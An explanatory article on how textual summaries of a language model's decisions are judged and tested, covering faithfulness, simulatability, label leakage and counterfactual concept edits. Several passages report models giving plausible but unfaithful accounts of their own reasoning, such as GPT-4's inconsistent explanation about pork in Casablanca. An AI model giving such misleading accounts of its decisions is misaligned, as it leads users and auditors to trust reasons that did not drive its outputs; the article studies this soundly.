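# Textual summaries of what drives a language model's decisions, and how they are tested

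## What a textual summary of a decision claims

A language model can classify film reviews as positive or negative, answer a legal question or grade an essay. It does this with arithmetic on long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. A textual summary of such a decision is a short text, usually a sentence or two, that claims to state what drove it. Developers and auditors want these summaries because they need to know whether a model made a decision for a reason that will apply to other cases or because of an accident of wording. Some summaries are based on scores for individual words, and some on patterns inside the model. Many come from the model itself, when a user asks it to explain its answer. The model that made the decision is called the target model, to distinguish it from the model that writes the summary, which is often a different one.

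### From text to decision

Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens, a step called attention, then processes each position by itself in a feed-forward step, and adds both results to the vector already there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer ℓ as

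$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where *h* is the vector at one token position. That vector, at one layer and one position, is an activation, and *From Directions to Cones* (2025) uses the word in the same sense. After the last layer the model converts the activation at the final token into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

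A decision comes down to comparing some of those probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, give a model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probability that "positive" comes next with the probability that "negative" does. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for text classifiers, applies the softmax to the logits of the permitted labels alone. With two labels this gives

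$$p(\text{positive}) = \frac{e^{v_{\text{pos}}}}{e^{v_{\text{pos}}} + e^{v_{\text{neg}}}}$$

where *v* stands for a logit. If the logits are 6.1 for "positive" and 3.8 for "negative", the positive label gets a probability of 0.91, however unlikely both words were beside the rest of the vocabulary.

*Beyond the Next Token* (2025) describes the other common procedure, in which the model writes out an answer and the user looks for the label in it. The decision then spreads over many tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. Encoders, an older family of models that includes BERT, produce a vector for each token rather than generating text. Developers train them on labelled examples to output a label directly.

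### An invented review

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" and labels it positive. The classifier, reviews and figures in this example are invented. To find out why the classifier chose that label, a developer tries two variants of the sentence.

| Review | Label | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| The plot is thin, but the acting is superb | positive | 0.91 |
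| The acting is superb, but the plot is thin | negative | 0.12 |
| The acting is thin, but the plot is superb | positive | 0.89 |

Here are four candidate summaries of the decision on the original review:

- "The reviewer finds the plot weak and admires the acting."
- "The model weighed the thin plot against the superb acting and gave the acting more weight."
- "The model responded to the opinions in the review."
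- "The model went by the opinion after 'but' and disregarded the one before it."

The sentence about what the reviewer admires accurately describes the review, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the words about the plot affected the model. A summary of an input condenses the whole text, while a summary of a decision includes only what the decision depends on, and the two can differ a lot. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, used this distinction in a system for rating beers. One network selected a few phrases from a review, a second predicted the ratings from those phrases alone, and the training penalised selections that were long or scattered. In their illustration, the phrase behind a five-star rating for look is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". A summary of the same review would also have to mention the aroma and the drinker's doubts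 about whether the beer was true to style.

For appearance, about 96% of the words that the best version selected were in sentences that human annotators had marked as being about appearance. That figure measures agreement with people. We know the prediction is based on the selected phrases because the second network receives nothing else. But the phrases only show where the evidence is, and a reader still has to guess what about them led the network to predict five stars.

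The explanation that the acting outweighed the plot is the convincing one, but it is false of this classifier. Reversing the clauses keeps both opinions, so the label should have stayed positive if the explanation were true, but it flipped. The explanation also implies a negative label for a review that describes thin acting and a superb plot, but the model gave a positive one.

The same story would be a fairly good justification of the correct answer. A justification gives reasons for believing that the review is positive, and those reasons would be just as good if the model had tossed a coin. The difference matters most when the model is wrong. If the person who wrote the reversed review gave the film four stars, the negative label is a mistake. An argument for the positive label can't explain why the model chose the negative one, but a summary of the decision still has to. *Towards Faithfully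 Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) advises against using human-provided correct answers to test whether an explanation is true of a model, because such answers bring in people's views of what the model should have done.

The summary "The model responded to the opinions in the review" is true but almost useless, because all three reviews contain opinions and yet their labels differ. It would also fit any sentiment classifier that works. The summary about the word "but" fits every row of the table and also helps a reader predict the label of a new review. For example, "The photography is lovely, but the ending drags" should be labeled negative. Researchers call this kind of help simulatability. The summary is still incomplete, because it doesn't cover reviews without a "but".

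A heat map, by contrast, colours each word of the input by its attribution, a score for how much that word contributed to the output. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared several ways of computing these scores on three classification tasks and three kinds of network. They found that the techniques can disagree about the same text, and sometimes contradict one another. Even if the scores for the invented review are right, and pick out "but", "acting" and "superb", the map is compatible with both the weighing story and the summary about "but". Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that scores for single tokens cannot capture how tokens jointly influence a prediction. A sentence can describe that joint influence, so it claims more than the map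 does and can be wrong in more ways.

### Drivers, faithfulness and plausibility

A driver is a feature of the input, or of the model's internal state, that would change the decision if it were changed. The order of the clauses is a driver in the invented case. The word "superb" is also a driver if replacing it with "dreadful" turns the label negative. If replacing "acting" with "photography" leaves the label positive, then "acting" is not a driver, however prominent it is in the review.

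Some drivers of a decision do not appear in the input text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked the model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The question does not contain the word "Texas", so no ranking of its words could have included this driver. Šekrst and Geld stress the caveat that the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the original, although the changed answer came from the original model.

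The two standard terms for judging an explanation are plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They concede that the field has no standard account of what a model's "reasoning process" is. For a textual summary, faithfulness is how accurately the text reports what drove the decision. This definition is narrower, but we can test a summary against it by changing a supposed driver and seeing what happens. The weighing story is plausible but unfaithful. The summary about "but" is faithful, though many readers would probably find it less plausible because it describes a rather crude habit.

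Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility instead. An explanation can also help people in their work without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights always misstated what the model relied on.

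They also reject the idea that faithfulness is all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will diverge from what the model did on some inputs. They think it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs. This standard suits short texts, because one or two sentences can't fully describe billions of arithmetic operations. But it also counts "the model responded to the opinions in the review" as faithful, even though that says little about the decision, so a summary needs to be informative as well as true.

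### One decision or many, and who writes the text

The summary about "but" concerns a single decision. Without the reference to this review, it becomes a much broader claim, a rule that the model follows the clause after "but" in any review containing the word. "The cast is nothing but superb" has no opposing clauses, and in a review of twenty sentences one "but" may hardly matter. Such cases would be evidence against the rule but not against the account of the original decision. A rule that holds for most reviews can also be false of the one that somebody is complaining about. Lei and colleagues mention earlier work of both kinds, in which some researchers extracted if-then rules or decision trees from an entire trained network and others fitted a simple substitute model around a single input.

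Summaries also differ in where their content comes from. A person or a program can write one from evidence collected about the target model, such as word scores, activations or the model's labels for altered inputs. The target model can also write the summary itself, which makes it a self-explanation. Sun sorts systems that produce such texts by how the answer and the explanation depend on each other. A system may predict an answer *y* from the input *x* and then generate an explanation *z* from *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*). It may also generate the explanation first and predict the answer from *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), or produce the two together. An explanation generated after the answer cannot have influenced it, but one generated before might have, which is part of the appeal of a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before answering. *State over Tokens* (2025) cautions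 that such reasoning can be a valid way to reach the answer without being how the model computed it.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) are sceptical of self-explanations because, they argue, the process that generates the answer also generates the explanation and has no separate information about how the answer arose. This is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that the explanations are worthless. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations from every model it tested improved predictions of that model's behaviour, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

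A text based on evidence can also be unfaithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a language model which turns attribution scores into prose can over-interpret them, leave things out or invent causal claims. Given a map that marks "acting" and "superb", a fluent person or model will easily arrive at the weighing story. Šekrst and Geld raise the related worry that a sentence a model generates from an activation may contain enough information to identify the activation and still misdescribe what it does.

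### Why fluent text passes for faithful

The four candidate summaries of the film review read much alike, and three of them have the same grammatical form. Nothing in the wording of the weighing story shows that it is false. Training makes wording an even poorer guide to whether a summary is true. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems that learn to explain from examples of human explanations. These systems learn to produce the kind of thing a person would write, but nothing in the process guarantees that it is true of the model. General-purpose chatbots are rewarded in training for coherent and helpful replies, and Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that this makes their explanations seem more informative than they may be.

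In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates eight hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Of five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answers, another also saw R1's own reasoning text, and a third saw arguments for each answer written by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which had no part in producing the answers. Participants rated whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. V3's arguments got a favourable rating in 83.0% of responses, and R1's own reasoning in 56.5%. Raw reasoning text may be harder to read, which would explain some of the gap, but would also mean that the ratings partly reflected readability rather than insight into the model.

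The effect on trust is less clear than the paper's summary implies. V3's arguments raised acceptance of correct answers from 60.4% to 74.0%, and of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. Each percentage is based on only about a hundred judgments, so the increase for wrong answers could easily be chance. R1's reasoning text did not increase acceptance of wrong answers (54.0%). The helpfulness ratings are stronger evidence that people believe a text reveals a process it had no part in.

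*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people flawed chains of reasoning and found that their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's output. A reader who already thinks the film review is positive is therefore less likely to notice that the weighing story is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive account of the reasons, and takes that account for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge's beliefs about the model have legal consequences for the defendant.

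## Testing a summary by predicting the model's outputs

In the film-review example, the summary about "but" helped a reader predict how the classifier would label a new review. Researchers score summaries by giving them to a simulator, which is a person or another language model, and counting how often it correctly predicts the target model's output. A prediction is correct if it matches that output, even when the output is a mistake. For example, if the target model labels a glowing review negative, the correct prediction is "negative".

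### Accuracy with and without the summary

A simulator often does well with no summary at all, because anyone can guess what a competent classifier will do with "a dreadful film". What matters is the gain in accuracy that the summary brings:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{1}\big[s(x_i,e_i)=\hat{y}_i\big]-\mathbb{1}\big[s(x_i)=\hat{y}_i\big]\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $e_i$ is the summary of the decision on it, $\hat{y}_i$ is the target model's output and $s$ is the simulator's prediction. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. If a simulator predicts 74 of 100 outputs correctly from the reviews alone and 91 with the summaries, the gain is 0.17. A single decision contributes 1, 0 or −1, where −1 means the simulator was right without the summary and wrong with it.

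*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes two tests in which people predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. In the forward test, users studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, users saw an input, its true label and the model's prediction, and predicted the model's output for an altered version of that input, first without explanations and then with them. The paper attributes the improvement between rounds to the explanations, although a second attempt at the same inputs could bring some improvement by itself.

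### Label leakage

An explanation can easily score well on the forward test by revealing the model's output. "The model labelled this review positive because it is a positive review" lets a simulator predict the output perfectly but explains nothing. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this label leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They studied two tasks: answering multiple-choice commonsense questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They estimated that explanations written by people revealed the answer for about 85% of the questions and 97% of the sentence pairs.

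They don't regard leakage as a fault in itself. An account of why a classifier chose "positive" will usually make the label obvious, and the summary about "but" does so for anyone who has read the review. Their aim was to find out whether a text contributes anything beyond the answer. To do this, they hide the input and let the simulator predict the output from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, they count the explanation as leaking. They then compute the average gain separately for the leaking and the non-leaking explanations, and take the mean of the two:

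$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability. Suppose 80 of the 100 summaries in the example above leak. On those 80, the simulator improves from 60 correct predictions to 80, a gain of 0.25. On the other 20, it drops from 14 to 11, a gain of −0.15. The plain gain is still 0.17, but the adjusted score is only 0.05 because it gives the 20 non-leaking summaries the same total weight as the 80 leaking ones.

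Their simulator was T5-Base, a small language model that they trained on the target model's outputs. During training they randomly removed either the input or the explanation, so that the simulator could later predict from one without the other. One system wrote its explanations from the input alone. With these explanations, the simulator predicted 93.7% of the system's outputs on sentence pairs, but the adjusted score was −15.8 percentage points. The non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator. The best system drafted an explanation for every possible answer before choosing an answer. It scored 6.7 points on sentence pairs and 10.3 on the questions, compared with 4.3 and 14.7 for explanations that people wrote.

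Giving both groups equal weight means that if 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half of the score. This is probably why some of the estimates are so uncertain. For example, the 95% confidence interval around the best system's 6.7 points extends about 4.5 points either way.

Three of the researchers also acted as simulators on 600 examples. Their judgments of which explanations leaked the answer agreed fairly well with T5's, with a rank correlation of 0.53. Agreement about the gain on individual examples was weaker, at 0.29, partly because people could often predict an output from the input alone when T5 could not. Crowd workers then rated the quality of explanations, but their ratings did not follow the adjusted scores. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer, so readers can think an explanation is good largely because it agrees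 with the output.

### Predicting the answers to related questions

Leakage is much less of a problem if the simulator has to predict outputs for inputs other than the one the summary explains. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this idea to free-text explanations and called it counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will then expect the model to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

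GPT-4 once answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered "no".

The test begins with an input, the target model's answer and its explanation. Language models write related questions for which the explanation should imply an answer. Annotators decide what answer it implies, if any, and may use common knowledge to do so. For instance, the explanation "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies "yes" to "Can pigs use chopsticks?", because pigs are omnivores. If the explanation were "Omnivores can eat meat", it would imply no answer, and the researchers would drop the question. The target model then answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers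 with the annotators' predictions.

Precision is the share of these predictions that are right:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*}\mathbb{1}\big[h_e(x')=o_{x'}\big]$$

$C^*$ is the set of related questions that a person can answer from the explanation, $h_e(x')$ is the answer the person infers for question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ is the model's answer. Generality measures how varied those questions are, and equals one minus the average similarity between pairs of them. One of the three similarity measures that Chen and colleagues tried removes common words such as "can", then divides the number of words that two questions share by the number of distinct words across the two. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can swans fly?" share one word out of three, so if they were the only two questions, generality would be 0.67.

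These measures separate the summaries of the film review quite well. "The model responded to the opinions in the review" does not imply a label for any new review, so $C^*$ is empty and the summary fails before its precision can be computed. The summary about weighing does imply labels, and two of them were wrong. The summary about "but" would get high precision, though modest generality because it covers only reviews with two opposed clauses.

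Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, leading models in 2023, on two tasks. In StrategyQA, the model answers yes-or-no questions that require several facts. In the preference task, it chooses the better of two replies to an online post. People predicted the models' answers on StrategyQA, and GPT-4 predicted their choices on the preference task.

| Target model | When it explained | Precision, StrategyQA (%) | Precision, preference task (%) |
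|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | before answering | 77.3 | 86.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | after answering | 76.8 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4 | before answering | 81.1 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4 | after answering | 83.9 | 91.5 |

The researchers expected explanations given before the answer to be more precise than those given after it, since the earlier ones could have influenced the answer, but they found no clear difference. Across explanations of the same input, precision had almost no correlation with people's plausibility ratings (about 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the method). The raters' agreement with one another was far higher, at almost 0.4, so noisy ratings can't explain the result. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not improve their precision. Precision did not correlate with generality either.

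A precision of about 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because precision, unlike the gain, does not subtract what a simulator could achieve without the explanation. Guessing would give 50% on yes-or-no questions. The models answered about 76% of the StrategyQA questions correctly, so a well-informed reader who ignored the explanations and gave the true answers would match the models about that often on the original questions, and perhaps nearly as often on the related ones.

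To check that precision could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and made it argue for the wrong answer. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But these explanations were false as well as unfaithful, and their falsehood alone could account for much of the drop. A reader who believes a false argument will expect false answers to related questions, while a well-informed model will mostly give true ones.

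The predictions were also uncertain. Annotators agreed with one another at 0.50 for StrategyQA and only 0.27 for the preference task, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 agreed with them about as well as they did with each other, which supports using it as a simulator, but the task is just as vague for GPT-4. The high precision on the preference task therefore deserves less confidence. Later studies kept the counterfactual design. One of them, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), compares verbalised word scores with models' own rationales.

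### ConSim: language models as simulators

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers comparing many kinds of explanation have used language models as simulators. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduces an automated protocol for testing explanations of text classifiers in terms of concepts, which are found as patterns in the classifier's activations. The simulator's instructions list a few words that strongly activate each concept and a sign showing how much the concept supports or opposes a class. An explanation of the class "dentist" might list "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as supporting evidence.

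The simulator first reads a description of the task, which in some versions includes the concepts that matter for each class. It then studies 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and, in some conditions, explanations. Finally, it predicts the outputs for 20 new texts without seeing their explanations, which would give away the outputs. The classifier is right on half of the 40 texts and wrong on the other half, so the simulator can't predict all its outputs just by answering correctly. The score is the simulator's accuracy, which the researchers compare with its accuracy under the same conditions without explanations.

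Testing more than 23,000 combinations of settings with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator cost about seven dollars. Explanations made no detectable difference when the instructions used the real class names. The researchers suspected that the simulator was classifying the texts itself without using the concepts, so they replaced names such as "Surgeon" with codes such as "Class_0". Explanations then clearly helped. Across all settings, three of the five methods for finding concepts ranked above having no explanation, and two ranked below. Two Gemini models gave similar rankings. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown that people would rank the methods the same way.

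A partly different team, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the experiment with new classifiers and simulators. They used six datasets: biographies to sort by occupation (BIOS), two sets of film reviews (IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes), news items to sort by topic (AG News) and two sets of short texts to sort by emotion (Emotion and GoEmotions). The simulators were Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew 50 samples of texts for each task and pooled them in groups of five, so each score reflects 100 predictions instead of 20. They also added explanations based on word scores and free-text rationales. Every simulator received the task description and one of these combinations:

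| Prompt | 20 texts with the classifier's outputs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | no | none |
| B2 | yes | none |
| C1 | no | concepts important for each class |
| C2 | yes | concepts important for each class |
| C3 | yes | concepts for each class and for each of the 20 texts |
| A | yes | word scores for each of the 20 texts |
| R | yes | a free-text rationale for each of the 20 texts |

The ranking of concept methods stayed broadly the same as before, but explanations helped little when the class names were real. Concepts generally raised the scores of Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 by one to three percentage points, from averages in the mid-60s. Word scores produced a statistically significant gain only for Qwen, and rationales produced none for any of the three. Llama scored lower with every kind of explanation than with no explanation.

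The result for rationales is weak evidence about self-explanations, because a separate small language model wrote the rationales. That model took no part in the classifications, so its text was unlikely to contain any information about the classifier beyond its output.

### Simulators that solve the task themselves

The balance of right and wrong outputs makes it possible to work out what a score means. Let $a$ be the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator matches, and $b$ the share of its errors:

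$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b$$

A simulator that always gives the true label scores 0.5, because it matches the classifier only on the half of the test texts that the classifier got right. On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 with prompt B1, which contains nothing about the classifier except the names of its classes. In a test of 100 texts, a score of 0.7 means 70 matches. At most 50 of those can be on texts the classifier got right, so the simulator must have matched at least 20 of the classifier's 50 errors, or 40%, without seeing any of its outputs.

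The simulator can't have learned this from an explanation. Probably either the same texts mislead both the simulator and the classifier, or some of the "true" labels are doubtful. Either way, we can't judge an explanation from a score of 0.7 until we compare that score with the one under B1 or B2.

The IMDB film reviews give more direct evidence that simulators do the classification themselves. With the bare task description, every simulator gave the true label for more than 90% of the reviews, but its predictions matched the classifier's outputs only about half the time. The formula implies this result for a simulator that just answers correctly. Predictions also changed little between prompts on the other datasets. Averaged over all datasets and simulators, any two prompts led to the same prediction for 77% to 90% of the texts.

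Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators' own knowledge of the task mostly determines their predictions. They add that this does not prove the simulators ignored the explanations, which may have contained little useful information. One comparison makes a lack of useful information less convincing as the reason. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as evidence for "dentist", while another gave only "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against it. Both methods scored 0.712, even though the dental words are more informative. Telling the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output, even where it would disagree, generally lowered the scores. The explanations helped most clearly on GoEmotions, where the simulators had to separate labels as close as anger and annoyance and could rely less on their own judgment.

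### A baseline that names the class

Replacing the class names with codes should stop the simulator from classifying the texts directly. The simulator still has to work out which code stands for which class, and explanations can reveal this. To show how much this matters, the team invented an almost completely uninformative explanation method that uses the class names themselves as concepts. For example, it explains an output of "surgeon" with the concept "surgeon".

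When the real class names were visible, the method did no better than no explanation (a difference of 0.002). When codes such as "Class_0" replaced the names, it beat every real method, scoring on average 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than its best competitor. It links "Class_0" to "surgeon", and the simulator can then classify the texts by itself, as it could when the real names were visible. Removing the class names from explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, since words like "operations", "scalpel" and "theatre" would also reveal the class.

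This leak differs from the one Hase and colleagues corrected for. Their method detects explanations that give away the output on the input to be predicted. In ConSim, the simulator has no explanations of the test texts, but the meaning of the codes leaks instead. The clear gains in the original study therefore can't count as evidence that concepts describe how a classifier decides, because some or all of each gain may have come from decoding the labels.

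The replication recommends that every anonymised test include a baseline that leaks the labels, so that a real method has to do better than a list of class names. It also recommends using new or difficult tasks, enough samples for stable estimates, and several simulators, preferably capable ones, with separate results for each. Reports should give the size of a gain as well as its statistical significance.

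Another recommendation is to include more of the classifier's errors in the test. If 80% of the outputs are errors, a simulator that always gives the true label scores only 0.2. This works less well when there are only two labels, because a simulator can infer from the examples that the classifier is usually wrong, pick the wrong label every time, and score 0.8 with no other information about the classifier.

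All four simulators were fairly small, with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and predicted without step-by-step reasoning. Larger models may make better use of explanations, but they are also better at classifying texts, which would make them more likely to solve the task themselves instead of predicting the model's output. It is therefore hard to say whether they would score higher or lower.

### From "it helps prediction" to "it is faithful"

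Researchers interpret a gain in different ways. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a measure of usefulness, which Sun distinguishes from faithfulness. Chen and colleagues describe simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a person makes the predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses a normalised version of the gain as a faithfulness metric, on the principle that more faithful explanations allow more accurate predictions about related inputs.

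By that principle, a faithful summary should help a simulator predict the model's outputs, but there are exceptions. Chen and colleagues point out that the full table of a model's weights is perfectly faithful but useless to a human simulator. The metric relies on the converse, that a summary which improves prediction is faithful. There is a reasonable argument for this. Without the summary, the simulator has only the input and its own knowledge, so if the summary raises its accuracy, the text must have supplied something relevant to the model's behaviour. A false account of the decision would seldom do this by luck across many varied inputs.

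A summary may also improve predictions by supplying facts about the world. Someone who learns from an explanation that few restaurants in Casablanca serve pork will answer more questions about Moroccan food correctly, and will therefore agree more often with any model that is usually right. Testing on the model's errors removes much of this advantage. Another remedy is to compare the model's own explanations with an outside observer's, which could supply the same facts. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that models have an advantage over outside observers in explaining themselves, and infers that their explanations contain information an outsider cannot get. This is good evidence against the objection, though an explanation can contain inside information and still be wrong about which feature drove the decision.

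A summary can also help a simulator by acting as a code for the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random words when the model is right and random commas when it is wrong. In a task with two labels, these highlights would raise a simulator's accuracy a good deal, because it could give its own answer when it sees highlighted words and the opposite answer when it sees highlighted commas. Leakage adjustment would not catch this, because the highlights reveal little about the label to anyone who hasn't read the input. Counterfactual tests are better at catching it, because a highlighted comma in one review doesn't help the simulator predict how the model will treat another.

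Counterfactual tests have more trouble catching a false summary when it names something that usually accompanies the real driver. Suppose a sentiment classifier responds to exclamation marks. The summary "The model looks for enthusiastic praise" is false, but enthusiastic reviewers use a lot of exclamation marks, so a simulator with this summary will predict most labels correctly, even on new reviews. A harder test input, such as "A stunning film from start to finish.", would reveal the mistake because it is enthusiastic but has no exclamation mark.

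This reply is right, but someone has to think of exclamation marks. When a language model writes the related inputs from the summary, as in Chen and colleagues' test, it will tend to vary what the summary mentions and leave everything else as people normally write it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which inputs the generator produces, and that it probably misses many relevant ones.

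## Testing a summary by changing what it names

A developer who suspects that a classifier responds to exclamation marks can test this without a simulator. She can delete the marks from an enthusiastic review, leave the words alone, and see whether the label changes. She can also tone down the praise and keep the marks. The same method works for any summary that names a concept, meaning a property that people can name, such as praise of the acting. If the summary is right, changing only a concept it names as a driver should change the output, and changing only a concept it rules out should not.

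### The causal effect of a concept

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define the effect of a concept on a single decision as the difference between two outputs:

$$\text{effect}(x,\,c \to c') = f(x_{c \to c'}) - f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for the original text, such as the probability of each label, and $x_{c \to c'}$ is the text as it would have been if the concept had the value $c'$ instead of $c$. For the invented film review, two edits might give these results:

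| Review | Probability of "positive" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The plot is thin, but the acting is superb | 0.91 | |
| The plot is thin, but the acting is dreadful | 0.04 | −0.87 |
| The plot is gripping, but the acting is superb | 0.93 | +0.02 |

The opinion of the acting clearly drove this decision. The plot's small effect is weaker evidence against its influence than it looks, because the probability could not have risen by more than 0.09. The probability has more room to rise in the version with dreadful acting, where it starts at 0.04. If "gripping" raises it only to 0.06 there, the claim that the model weighed the plot against the acting is doubtful.

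Averaging the effect over many texts gives a figure for the model as a whole, which suits a summary that states a general rule. But an average can hide effects in individual texts. If a concept adds 0.4 to the probability in half of the reviews and subtracts 0.4 in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it changes the probability in every review.

### Who writes the edited texts

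To build the CEBaB dataset, crowdworkers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each edit made one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned and kept everything else the same. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The originals and edits total 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled each text, and the majority label matched the editor's intention for 99% of the edits.

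When a review's description of the food was changed from negative to positive, a BERT classifier's predicted star rating rose by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in people's ratings. The same change for service raised the model's prediction by 1.42 stars but people's ratings by only 0.98. Someone who explained the model's ratings by imagining how a person would rate the restaurant would therefore underestimate how much service affects them.

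Abraham and colleagues used the measured effects to score six methods that estimate a concept's effect without using the edited review. The methods give their estimates as numbers, but a sentence such as "the food drove this rating" is also a claim about a concept's effect. Most of the six methods did worse than a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the model's outputs on the two reviews. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the baseline used the direction of the concept's change and several of the methods did not.

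Language models can write edits much more cheaply than people, and in earlier work their edits predicted the CEBaB effects better than other methods. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue that this success is misleading. People and language models both tend to change as few words as possible, so close agreement may only show that the model edits like a person.

Their alternative is to write down the causal structure first and generate the texts from it. In one of their three datasets, a model reads an interview with a nurse and predicts whether the nurse will experience violence at work. Equations determine the nurse's characteristics. The department, coded from 0 to 3, depends on gender (0 for female, 1 for male), race (0 to 3) and a random term:

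$$\text{department} = \text{round}(0.5\,\text{gender} + 0.4\,\text{race} + 0.4 + \varepsilon)$$

Suppose a male nurse has race coded 0 and a random term of 0.7. The sum is 1.6, which rounds to 2, the code for psychiatry. Changing the gender to female and keeping the random term gives 1.1, which rounds to 1, the code for intensive care. GPT-4o then writes both interviews from these characteristics, using the same template and background facts. Because the interviews differ in both gender and department, the measured effect of changing gender includes the effect of changing department.

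If the department changes along with the nurse's gender, the test measures how the prediction would differ if the nurse were a woman in this invented world, where gender influences the department. It doesn't isolate the effect of gender, so the summary "the nurse's gender drove the prediction" could pass even if the model reacted only to the department. Changing only the gender is a better way to find out what the model used in the text.

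Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. One score is how often a method correctly identifies which of two concept changes raises a label's probability more. The best method, which searches for similar texts using a classifier trained on the task, scored 0.74. Edits by the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.49, about the same as guessing. Part of this failure comes from Gemini not having the equations that set the rules of the test's invented world.

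Toker and colleagues also compared four ways of instructing Gemini. By their own figures, Gemini did better when told to keep every other concept fixed (0.58) than when told to let dependent concepts change (0.54), although they describe the second instruction as the best. Generated texts also don't always express the intended concept values. Annotators found 94.2% of these values across the three datasets, but only 84.7% in the job application dataset.

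### Edits that change more than the concept

Even a careful edit changes the wording along with the concept. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, the model changed 14.1% of its answers, so the first result alone doesn't show that gender influences the model's diagnoses.

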